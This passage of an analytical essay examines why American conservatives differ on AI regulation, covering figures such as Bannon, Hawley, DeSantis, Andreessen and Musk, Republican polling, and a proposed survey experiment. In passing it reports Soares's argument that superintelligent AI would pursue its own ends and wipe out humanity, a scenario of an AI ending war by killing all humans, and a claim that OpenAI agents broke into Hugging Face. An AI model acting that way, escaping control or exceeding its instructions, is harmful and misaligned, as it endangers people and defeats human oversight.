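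Bannon's proposals are milder than his language. In WYSO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he said he wanted to regulate AI without halting American development, and suggested something like the Atomic Energy Commission, which once oversaw nuclear technology. He answered the objection that a slowdown would help China by saying that Washington should cut China off from American technology and then take its time. He also worries about ordinary politics, and told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that Trump was losing young voters who feared AI would take their jobs.

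In these interviews, Bannon does not complain that chatbots lean left. Stokes devotes part of his article to "woke" chatbots but doesn't quote Bannon in that part. Bannon had also warned of "human 2.0" and the replacement of *homo sapiens* while Biden was president, in remarks transcribed by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog. His case for restraint doesn't depend on chatbots being biased, though he may well think they are.

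The same is true of Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism. He defined transhumanism for Blaze Media as the quest to use technology "to go beyond the human". He told Transformer that building AI was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" because its makers want to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God". He also has practical worries, such as job losses and chatbots that lure children into suicide, and wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of AI companies, as Mitchell reports. But he expects culture to matter more than law in deciding how much AI Americans accept. None of these arguments concerns political bias.

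Tucker Carlson has brought the fear of runaway AI to a large conservative audience without clearly endorsing it. In September 2026 he interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for almost two hours. Soares argued that companies are racing to build machines smarter than any human without understanding what they are doing, and that such machines would probably pursue their own ends. He said humanity would then die out as a side effect, much as humans have wiped out other species without hating them. He compared this to predicting that an amateur will lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. In the transcript in Secondo Piano News' *Perché l'IA è pericolosa?* (2026), Carlson mostly asks questions, so the interview is weak evidence of his own opinion and no evidence about the censorship complaint.

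In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for The American Conservative wrote that he had lived through predictions of nuclear winter and climate catastrophe and was sceptical of another apocalypse. But by September 2026 he found some of the AI scenarios alarmingly plausible. He imagined a machine ordered to end war that did so by killing all humans.

### Hawley and DeSantis on the power of companies

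Hawley's speech to NatCon is the clearest case of someone combining the censorship complaint with support for a frontier rule. He began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who searched for a plant that would let him escape death, and accused Silicon Valley's "tech barons" of the same quest. He argued that transhumanism is inherently a project for an elite, because it tries to overcome the limits that ordinary people share, and that it could not coexist with America's founding belief in the worth and liberty of the common man.

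Hawley then described twenty years of technology as a transfer of power to companies. After complaining about addictive phones and the collection of personal data, he said, "They decide who can speak and who not." Later in the speech he said the government "should inspect all of these frontier AI systems" to understand what the companies planned to build. He had already proposed other remedies, including a right to sue over the use of personal data and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

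Senator Josh Hawley's example shows that a conservative can believe technology companies censor people and also want the government to inspect their most advanced models, but not that the first belief led to the second. He mentions censorship in one line of a long speech, and that line is about the companies' power over speech in general, not left-wing chatbots. The excerpts in his office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025) leave out both that line and the call for inspections, and instead cover jobs, children and human dignity.

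Hawley's later writing also focuses on people rather than runaway machines. Despite its title, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026) is about employment, data centres and children, and in it he calls a child's bedroom AI's most dangerous frontier. He ends with C.S. Lewis's warning that the conquest of nature becomes the conquest of some men by others. His bill with Blumenthal does include tests for loss of control, though he seldom talks about that danger.

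Some conservatives think he has picked the wrong enemy. A writer in The American Conservative called transhumanism "a fringe notion" that worries conservatives more than its influence justifies.

Ron DeSantis is a useful test because few Republicans have made opposition to "wokeness" more central to their politics. In *Here Comes the AI Backlash*, Caldwell (2026) recalls that DeSantis removed it from Florida's public universities, and reports that he now urges his followers to reject AI's "transhumanist" strain "with every fiber of our being". Florida also passed its law against social media censorship while he was governor. If hostility to wokeness generally made Republicans resist rules on AI companies, DeSantis should have been among the first to do so.

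In June 2026 Ron DeSantis wrote that letting "transhumanists in Silicon Valley" do as they wanted was neither acceptable nor politically viable, according to The Western Journal's *Ron DeSantis Calls Out Fellow Republicans for an AI Blunder* (2026). Creative Loafing Tampa's *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman* (2026) reports that in October he attacked OpenAI's chief executive for saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. But these remarks don't mention machines escaping control, and the protections he sought in Florida covered children and people's likenesses. His record is therefore good evidence that an opponent of wokeness can favour regulating AI companies, but not that he would support a law like SB 53.

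### Human dignity and the family

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Transformer that the evangelical objection comes from the belief that God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, "not to be superseded by anything else". This objection differs from fear of losing control, because a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction would still supersede people. Better safety testing would therefore not satisfy someone who held this belief strictly.

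Religious conservatives disagree about how much restraint this calls for. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump adviser, signed the statement against superintelligence, which included a condition about control. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for much less. They wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and said they did not want it to slow down. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, who at NatCon called transhumanism a threat from the "boardrooms of hell," worries that chatbots may expose people to demonic influence. But she also told Stokes that she is "not a complete doomer" and welcomes AI as a tool.

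Staff at the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and child welfare, worry mainly about what AI products do to families. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology initiative, told Mitchell that the technology industry treats AI as fragile and in need of protection, while he thinks family life and children's well-being are fragile. He proposed a government working group on technology and the family, and a council to bring religious Americans into AI policy. His colleague Daniel Cochrane told NPR he worried that a broad federal ban on state rules would lead to inaction. He pointed to Hawley's GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for children.

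In the remarks these outlets report, neither man mentions runaway AI or left-wing bias, and neither do Moore, Steinhauser or the ministers in their reported remarks. These groups help explain why Republican states passed chatbot laws, but they are weaker evidence that conservatives want frontier rules. Their concerns also show how a conservative can come to support regulation without caring about the politics of chatbots.

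### The tech right's case

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump in 2024, explained his opposition to AI restrictions in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He rejected the fear of extinction, arguing that AI is code that people write and run. He said that because it is not alive and did not evolve through a struggle to survive, there is no reason to expect it to develop its own goals and decide to kill anyone.

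He also argued that governments and activists first demand restrictions on speech that almost everyone condemns, then extend them to opinions they dislike, as he believed they had done on social media. He expected people to learn, work and deal with institutions through AI, so a small group that sets its rules could have more power over opinion than any earlier censor.

Andreessen also compared campaigners for AI safety with those for Prohibition. Sincere reformers, whom he called "Baptists", gave moral cover to "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. He likened the heads of large AI companies to the bootleggers, because they would profit if regulation kept out smaller rivals. He wanted start-ups and open-source developers to be free to compete with these companies.

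David Sacks put the point about censorship more strongly in a 2025 interview with Andreessen's firm. He said "woke AI" was too mild a name for systems that could distort answers and rewrite history for whoever held power, and that the danger looked less like *The Terminator* than like *1984*. That October, according to Transformer, he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about AI's risks. People outside the investment world also worry about AI being used to control information. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, a column for the conservative site HotAir, lists this among AI's real dangers, along with cyberattacks and economic harm.

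Together, these arguments imply that a safety agency would put AI under political control to prevent an imaginary danger. The argument about political control is the stronger one, though it doesn't show that runaway AI is an imaginary danger. CISA's work on misinformation shows that officials can extend a security mission to speech, and they would be tempted to do the same with an AI system that millions of people consult.

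His dismissal of extinction depends on whether a machine needs desires of its own to do serious harm. Sam Altman said something similar when Carlson asked him in September 2025 whether AI was alive, answering that AIs "don't do anything unless you ask" (The Singju Post, 2025). Less than a year later, agents from Altman's own company broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was nowhere near an extinction, but it weakens the argument that software will stay within its instructions because it isn't alive. Soares's argument requires only that a machine pursue some objective very capably with people in the way, even if it isn't alive and hates no one.

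The populists also have a reply to the argument about political control. Bannon asked Stokes whether the "tech bros" or the American people would decide the country's direction. If the government stays out, someone at a company still decides what an AI system will say and do. Voters can't remove Altman or Zuckerberg the way they can remove officials who abuse their power over AI. Bannon's belief that nobody can reverse the process is another reason for caution, because a later government could repeal a bad speech rule but might be unable to recall a machine that had escaped control.

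Andreessen's answer is competition, because customers who dislike one company's model can use another. Competition works better against slanted chatbots than against AI that escapes human control. If one developer in ten is careless, customers who choose the other nine are still exposed to what the careless one releases.

### Whom they distrust

Both camps believe that powerful people could use AI to control the public, and both suspect large AI companies of wanting regulation for selfish reasons. In the NPR interview that WYSO republished, Bannon said new rules could give the biggest companies a competitive "moat", which is close to Andreessen's point about bootleggers. The camps disagree about who should hold power. Hawley wants government inspectors because he distrusts companies, while Sacks is more afraid of what inspectors would do with their power.

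This suggests that conservatives' positions depend more on whom they distrust than on how strongly they object to "woke AI". The table compares seven people, including two who do not fit this pattern.

| Person | Censorship complaint | Main object of distrust | Could AI escape control? | Position on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Against technology companies | Companies | Rarely argues it, but would test for it | Compulsory federal testing |
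| Ron DeSantis | Against social media companies | Companies, and Democrats' AI policies | No view reported | State rules to protect people from AI products |
| Steve Bannon | None reported about AI | Companies and China | Yes | A federal regulator |
| Marc Andreessen | Against governments and activists | Government, and large companies that seek its protection | No | Light regulation |
| David Sacks | Against governments | Government, and companies that seek regulation | Calls such warnings "fear-mongering" | Light regulation |
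| Jon Stokes | Against large AI companies | Large AI companies | Doubts superintelligence | Open-source AI that nobody controls centrally |
| Elon Musk | Against rival companies and Colorado | Rival companies, and some regulators | Yes | Slower development of powerful models |

How strongly these men complain about "woke AI" doesn't predict which policies they support. Hawley, Andreessen and Musk all accuse somebody of controlling speech through technology, but they want quite different policies. Their level of distrust is a better predictor. Hawley, DeSantis and Bannon are on one side and Sacks is on the other, with Andreessen closer to Sacks despite his suspicion of large companies.

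Stokes distrusts the largest AI companies as much as Hawley does, but his distrust appears to lead him to want more competitors instead of more rules. In his Blaze article, he complains that "Big Tech's chatbots are woke" because a small group of engineers and hired raters decides which answers count as good. Yet he treats the companies' warnings about dangerous AI as a bid for regulatory capture, and he hopes that open-source developers will spread the technology widely. He also points out that Andreessen and Peter Thiel, another investor allied with Trump, consider themselves opponents of Big Tech.

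Musk is the strongest counterexample to the idea that complaining about "woke AI" makes people oppose frontier safety rules. He called Google "woke" over Gemini's pictures, and his AI company sued Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination. But in August 2024 he posted on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In September 2026 he supported Amodei's call to slow the development of more powerful models, WYSO reports. He thus objected to rules about bias but supported rules about catastrophe. His motives may be mixed, since a slowdown could help his company catch up with its rivals.

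Musk and Stokes differ over whether AI could escape control, and that may explain their positions better than distrust does. Stokes doubts that superintelligence is coming, so a rule against it looks to him like a burden with no benefit. Musk has worried about it publicly for years. Belief in the danger also separates Bannon and Allen from Andreessen. It doesn't explain why family groups want chatbot rules, but those rules concern harms that people can already see. To support frontier rules, a conservative probably needs both some belief in the danger and enough trust in government to let it act.

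Explaining positions by distrust also risks being circular. If the only evidence that a politician distrusts companies is that he wants to regulate them, his distrust can't explain why he wants to. Hawley's speech partly avoids this problem because he names the companies as his target before proposing any rule, but a speaker who had already chosen his policy would order his speech the same way. Some conservatives are also suspicious of groups other than domestic companies and Washington. *Trump*, an article by Clark (2026) for the conservative site RedState, describes the president's vow that "globalists" would never control superintelligence. A Republican who shared that fear might reject an international treaty but accept tests by CAISI.

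### What influence they have had

All these people sought an audience, and journalists quoted them partly because they are vivid or disagree with Trump. This group would not include a conservative who thinks AI safety is censorship but has told only his congressman. Their arguments show which combinations of belief are possible, but not how common each is among Republicans.

Reporters have traced few lawmakers' decisions to any of them. The strongest example is Blackburn, who retreated from the moratorium deal after Bannon and others contacted her office, as Transformer reports, though other advocates were pressing her too. The tech right's access to the White House is better documented. Mitchell notes that Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI under Sacks, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Trump's December order directed Sacks himself to help draft the proposed federal law. But their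 access isn't evidence of which argument worked. A White House that wanted to beat China would have welcomed advisers who favoured light regulation even if they had never mentioned censorship.

Tim Estes, who founded a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the groups opposed to the "tech accelerationist crowd" make up more than 80% of Trump's base. He gave no source for the figure.

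## What surveys and experiments show about Republican voters

Pollsters have asked Republicans about AI rules often enough to show roughly where they stand, but they have seldom tried to find out why.

### Before anyone complained about ChatGPT

In 2022, Republican officials already supported AI regulation less than Democrats did. Surveys of local policymakers across the United States that year and in 2023 found that Democrats' support was stronger and more consistent. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so complaints about its politics can hardly have created the gap. A general preference for less regulation of business is a more likely cause.

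Republican officials moved towards majority support for regulation between the two surveys, in the same period that conservatives began testing ChatGPT for left-wing bias. This is evidence against the claim that complaints about bias turned Republicans against AI rules, but it doesn't rule it out. ChatGPT also made AI seem more powerful, and Republican support might have risen further without the complaints. The second survey also came before Google's AI-generated pictures of the Founding Fathers, so it can't measure any effect they had. A gap in support existed before the complaints began, so they can explain at most any Republican reluctance beyond that gap.

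Starting in 2021, more Republicans than Democrats told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That difference had disappeared by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. Part of the change came from Democrats, 46% of whom were more concerned in 2023, Mahoning Matters reports.

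Republicans lost their lead over Democrats in concern about AI in daily life while complaints about "woke AI" were spreading, but this timing is weak evidence that the complaints reduced Republican support for safety rules. Someone who thinks chatbots push left-wing views has an extra reason to worry about AI in daily life, so the complaints should have widened the Republican lead.

### Do conservatives separate safety from bias?

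Most poll questions refer to "regulation" in general, which could mean rules on biological weapons or offensive jokes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) separated some of these subjects in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* They asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate, from 1 to 7, how important four features were when choosing an AI service. The American survey ran from 1 to 6 March 2024, shortly after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, so conservative irritation about "woke AI" was probably near a peak.

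The table gives the American results. The last column shows how the importance of each feature changed with each step towards "conservative" on a seven-point scale of political views, controlling for party, age, sex, education, use of AI and support for free speech.

| Feature | How the question described it | Average importance | Change per step towards "conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "accurate and reliable information or results" | 6.02 | −0.05 |
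| Safety | Measures against "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" | 5.65 | −0.04, not clearly different from zero |
| Bias mitigation | Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness between groups of people | 5.54 | −0.11 |
| Aspirational portrayal | Encouraging "positive societal values" | 4.55 | +0.02, not clearly different from zero |

The most liberal and most conservative answers are six steps apart, so the model predicts a gap between them of about 0.66 points on bias mitigation but only 0.24 on safety. This roughly fits the narrow reading, since conservatives gave less weight to fairness between groups but about the same weight to preventing dangerous output.

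The contrast between the bias and safety results is uncertain because their plausible ranges overlap, from −0.17 to −0.06 for bias and from −0.10 to 0.02 for safety. Both differences are small on a seven-point scale. Conservatives who had just seen Google's historical pictures did not, as a group, reject efforts to reduce bias, although some may have understood "bias" to mean bias against them.

The result for aspirational portrayals is odd because that feature comes closest to what critics thought Google had done. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that ideology particularly influences American support for it. But the figure they cite, 0.15, is the difference between ideology's effect in the United States and its effect in Germany. In their model of the American data alone, the effect is 0.02, which is close to zero. Perhaps conservatives read "positive societal values" as their own values.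 Democrats did rate the feature slightly higher than other respondents, by about a quarter of a point.

Americans who supported free speech more strongly cared more about accuracy, but their other three ratings did not clearly differ. The survey measured support for free speech by asking, for instance, whether people should be able to express any idea publicly, however controversial. If Americans saw restrictions on AI output as censorship, the strongest supporters of free speech should have cared less about having those restrictions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard AI output as equivalent to human speech.

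The study gives no separate averages for Republicans, who made up about 26% of the American sample, so its evidence is about conservatives, and the two groups are not identical. Its "safety" question also covers only what an AI system produces, not a model that escapes its developer's control or a legal duty to publish a safety plan. The question includes "harmful content", a phrase that many conservatives associate with censorship on social media. Conservatives in the study still valued safety about as much as liberals did, which is evidence against the idea that the word "safety" alone puts them off.

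### Republican opinion after Trump's victory

Republicans have become relatively more favourable to AI since late 2024. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026) describes an automated survey that has asked 11 American adults a day since 18 April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." Jones converts the answers to a scale from −3 to +3. The survey had 8,551 respondents by 31 May 2026.

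Republican support for AI development moved above Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed there. Support among Americans as a whole fell from an average of 0.99 in the first 30 daily samples to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones estimates that support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then began to fall.

Trump won the presidency a month before the parties changed places. Jones speculates that people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party controls the government. He also speculates that the growing commercialisation of AI may have appealed to Republicans, and that Elon Musk's association with AI may have put off Democrats.

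The timing fits the election better than the complaint about "woke AI". Google's Gemini episode took place two months before Jones began his survey, and Trump signed his order against "woke AI" seven months after the lines crossed. House Judiciary staff published their report on AI censorship in December 2024, but few voters probably read it. The complaint could also either lower Republican support for developing AI, because conservatives think AI is biased against them, or raise it, because they think the people who want to slow it down are censors. The effect of a party's return to power is easier to predict, and the data fit that prediction.

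But December 2024 is only an approximate date. Eleven people a day is about 330 a month, so if a third of them were Republicans, each monthly Republican average would be based on about 110 answers. Musk was also campaigning for Trump that autumn, so the timing isn't enough to separate his effect from the election's. The survey also has no question about rules, and someone can want companies to keep developing AI while wanting the government to test it.

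Pew's survey results on trust also suggest that views of AI regulation depend on which party is in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Tech Brew (2025). About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

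A change of president reassured many Republican voters about government oversight of AI. This is easier to explain if they object to particular regulators, such as Biden's officials or the European Union, than if most of them think oversight is censorship in itself. It fits the complaint about "woke AI" in one respect, since Republicans may trust Trump's government partly because he has promised to stop censorship. Their trust could also mean that they expect him to regulate very little. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% of all Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same about companies developing it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026).

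Polling on AI companies counts against the reverse claim, that complaints about "woke AI" strengthened Republican support for safety rules. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies similarly, according to the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations described in The Washington Times (2026). By 2026, Republicans had grown more positive and Democrats much more negative. Anger about biased chatbots may have made some Republicans want rules on the companies, as Blackburn hoped, but it did not turn the party's voters against the industry.

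### What Republicans say about particular rules

A majority of Republicans want more AI regulation. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. The Republican figure is perhaps more impressive than the gap between the parties, because Trump was president by then and agreeing implied some criticism of him.

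Surveys on specific safety measures mostly show smaller differences, but advocates paid for many of the surveys. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stricter rules, commissioned the polls described in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). The University of Maryland asked about a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The table lists the results. Wording without quotation marks is a summary of the question.

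| Proposal or opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Source | Advocates' poll? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 53% | 77% | Annenberg Public Policy Center | No |
| A "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release | 64% | 76% | Star-Telegram | Yes |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co | Yes |
| Congress should address loss of control | 82% | 87% | Tech.co | Yes |
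| No building of AI until it is controllable | 83% | 84% | Tech.co | Yes |
| A guaranteed off switch | 83% | 88% | Tech.co | Yes |
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% | University of Maryland | No |

Pre-release safety tests are close to what Hawley's bill would require. If the wholesale reading were common among Republican voters, they should have supported such tests less than Democrats did, but in this poll they did not. The same institute found a 12-point gap when it asked about a formal government review. Perhaps some Republicans who like testing worry about officials approving each model, which would fit the House Judiciary staff's argument about leverage. But Republicans could dislike government approval for many other reasons, and two polls with different wording can differ by several points for no meaningful reason.

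Questions like these make the proposals look more popular than they are. Respondents don't have to weigh an off switch against its drawbacks, and few people will tell a pollster that they want AI nobody can control. The institute's figures are therefore better evidence of the gap between the parties than of how many people would defend a safety law once someone attacked it.

The Maryland survey is more demanding because respondents consider arguments on both sides before deciding. One objection was that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who use such weapons. Most respondents still supported the treaty and an international agency to enforce it, although support had fallen from 81% in 2024 to 74%. The university's Program for Public Consultation (2025) questioned 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, a week or two after Trump's order against "woke AI". Three-quarters of Republicans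 still backed a strict international limit on a dangerous use of AI. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

The treaty result also depends heavily on how the question is framed. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether America should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, about six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate. Republicans seem to dislike international regulation in general but accept it for a weapon that frightens them. They may likewise dislike domestic "regulation", which reminds them of bureaucracy, but accept a "safety test", which reminds them of crash-testing a car.

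Competition with China does not reverse Republican opinion either. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey that asked voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents were, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it, even if it might mean losing the lead to China. The China argument that Johnson and Trump relied on had therefore not persuaded most of their own voters, at least in the form the pollster gave it.

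Some Republicans also accept the premise behind frontier rules. In a 2025 university poll reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Majorities in both parties, and 58% of Americans overall, agreed that government should strictly regulate AI. The researchers had expected a partisan split on this question because the parties divide over the regulation of business generally.

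The complaint about "woke AI" may still have lowered Republican support for safety rules. Without it, 80% of Republicans might have supported safety tests instead of 72%, and a single poll can't show that difference. But Republicans would then have been noticeably more supportive of the tests than Democrats. That is possible, since Republicans used to worry more about AI, but it would be surprising because their party is usually more suspicious of regulation. The complaint can't have made most Republican voters hostile to safety rules, because most are not hostile.

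### Experiments on messages

A search found no experiment that exposed Republicans to complaints about "woke AI" and then measured their support for frontier safety rules. Two related experiments suggest such a test would be worth running.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. A short text on one aspect of AI can therefore change what people think the government should do about it. Unlike those positive messages, however, complaints about "woke AI" give people a reason to distrust AI, and they could either increase or reduce support for rules.

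The other experiment used the accusation of political bias itself. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers gave some of 2,144 participants a mild or strong message about a chatbot's partisan bias, then measured how much participants still agreed with a misconception after talking to the chatbot. Belief in the bias made the chatbot less persuasive. People therefore take such accusations seriously enough to discount what an AI system tells them. But distrusting a chatbot's answers is a sensible response to the narrow complaint about political bias, and it need not affect anyone's opinion of testing AI systems for weapons risks.

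The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compared conservative messages more directly. Voters agreed more strongly with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Marc Andreessen. The institute, which wants tighter rules on AI companies, also found that Trump voters in Republican states favoured candidates who would regulate those companies. The comparison does not show whether reading a statement changed voters' views of any rule, because people can agree with a message that matches what they already thought.

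### A direct test of the push claim

A direct test would recruit only Republicans and assign them at random to read one of two short texts. One would describe Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers and ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump. The other would be neutral, perhaps a short history of the camera. Everyone would then answer separate questions about two kinds of rule:

- **A content rule:** should the law require AI companies to reduce racial and gender bias in their models' answers?
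- **A frontier rule:** should the law require companies to test whether their most advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish a safety plan?

If the complaint affects only views of content policy, the first text should lower support for the content rule but not change support for the frontier rule. If it makes people suspicious of AI safety as a whole, support for both should fall. If it makes them distrust the companies, support for the frontier rule should rise.

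The test needs a large sample. Suppose 70% of Republicans who read the neutral text support the frontier rule, and the complaint reduces this to 65%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist. With p₁ and p₂ as the two levels of support, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

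The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Putting in 0.70 and 0.65 gives 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,372, so each group needs about 1,400 Republicans. Ordinary polls are much too small for this. A survey of 1,000 voters might include 400 Republicans, and comparing two such surveys would reliably detect only changes of about nine points or more.

Showing that the complaint hurts one kind of rule more than the other is even harder. If different people answered each question, detecting a five-point difference between the two effects would take about 2,750 people in each of four groups, or 11,000 in total. Asking everyone both questions would reduce that number, because each person's two answers are related. Researchers would then have to vary the question order, since a question about racial bias might affect how people understand the one about weapons.

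Republican voters rarely hear the complaint about "woke AI" on its own, and a realistic test should allow for that. *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden's 2026 memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that the administration defended its plan to override state laws by pointing to "woke" laws such as Colorado's AI law and New York's RAISE Act. Hayden puts only the word "woke" in quotation marks, so the choice of examples may be his. If the administration called the RAISE Act "woke," it applied the word to a law about catastrophic risk.

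Both the word "woke" and the news that Trump's White House opposes the law could change a Republican's view of it in a message like that. To separate their effects, two more groups could be added, one reading that the White House opposes New York's law because it is "woke" and the other reading only that the White House opposes it. Any difference between these groups would come from the accusation. If both supported the law less than the neutral group did, and by the same amount, loyalty to Trump would be the better explanation.

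The researchers could also vary the rule's name, describing it to half the participants as an "AI safety law" and to the other half as an "AI security law", with identical duties. If Republicans have come to associate "safety" with censorship, they should prefer the "security" version. Lutnick's decision to remove "safety" from AISI's name suggests that he expected such a preference, but nobody appears to have measured it.

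Most Republicans will have heard some version of the complaint before they take part, which could hide its effect. A fifth group could therefore read a correction explaining that the proposed law covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and contains no rule on political speech. If suspicion of censorship is already lowering support, the correction should increase support, most of all among people who said beforehand that AI companies are biased against conservatives. If support stays the same, those Republicans either have other objections or don't believe the correction, and researchers could ask a follow-up question to find out which.

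The experiment would need 7,000 Republicans, with 1,400 in each of the five groups. Jones pays about 40 cents per respondent, including fees, for a two-minute survey. At that rate the responses would cost about $2,800, though a longer questionnaire might cost several times that. Recruiting 7,000 Republicans on a single survey platform might be harder than covering the cost.
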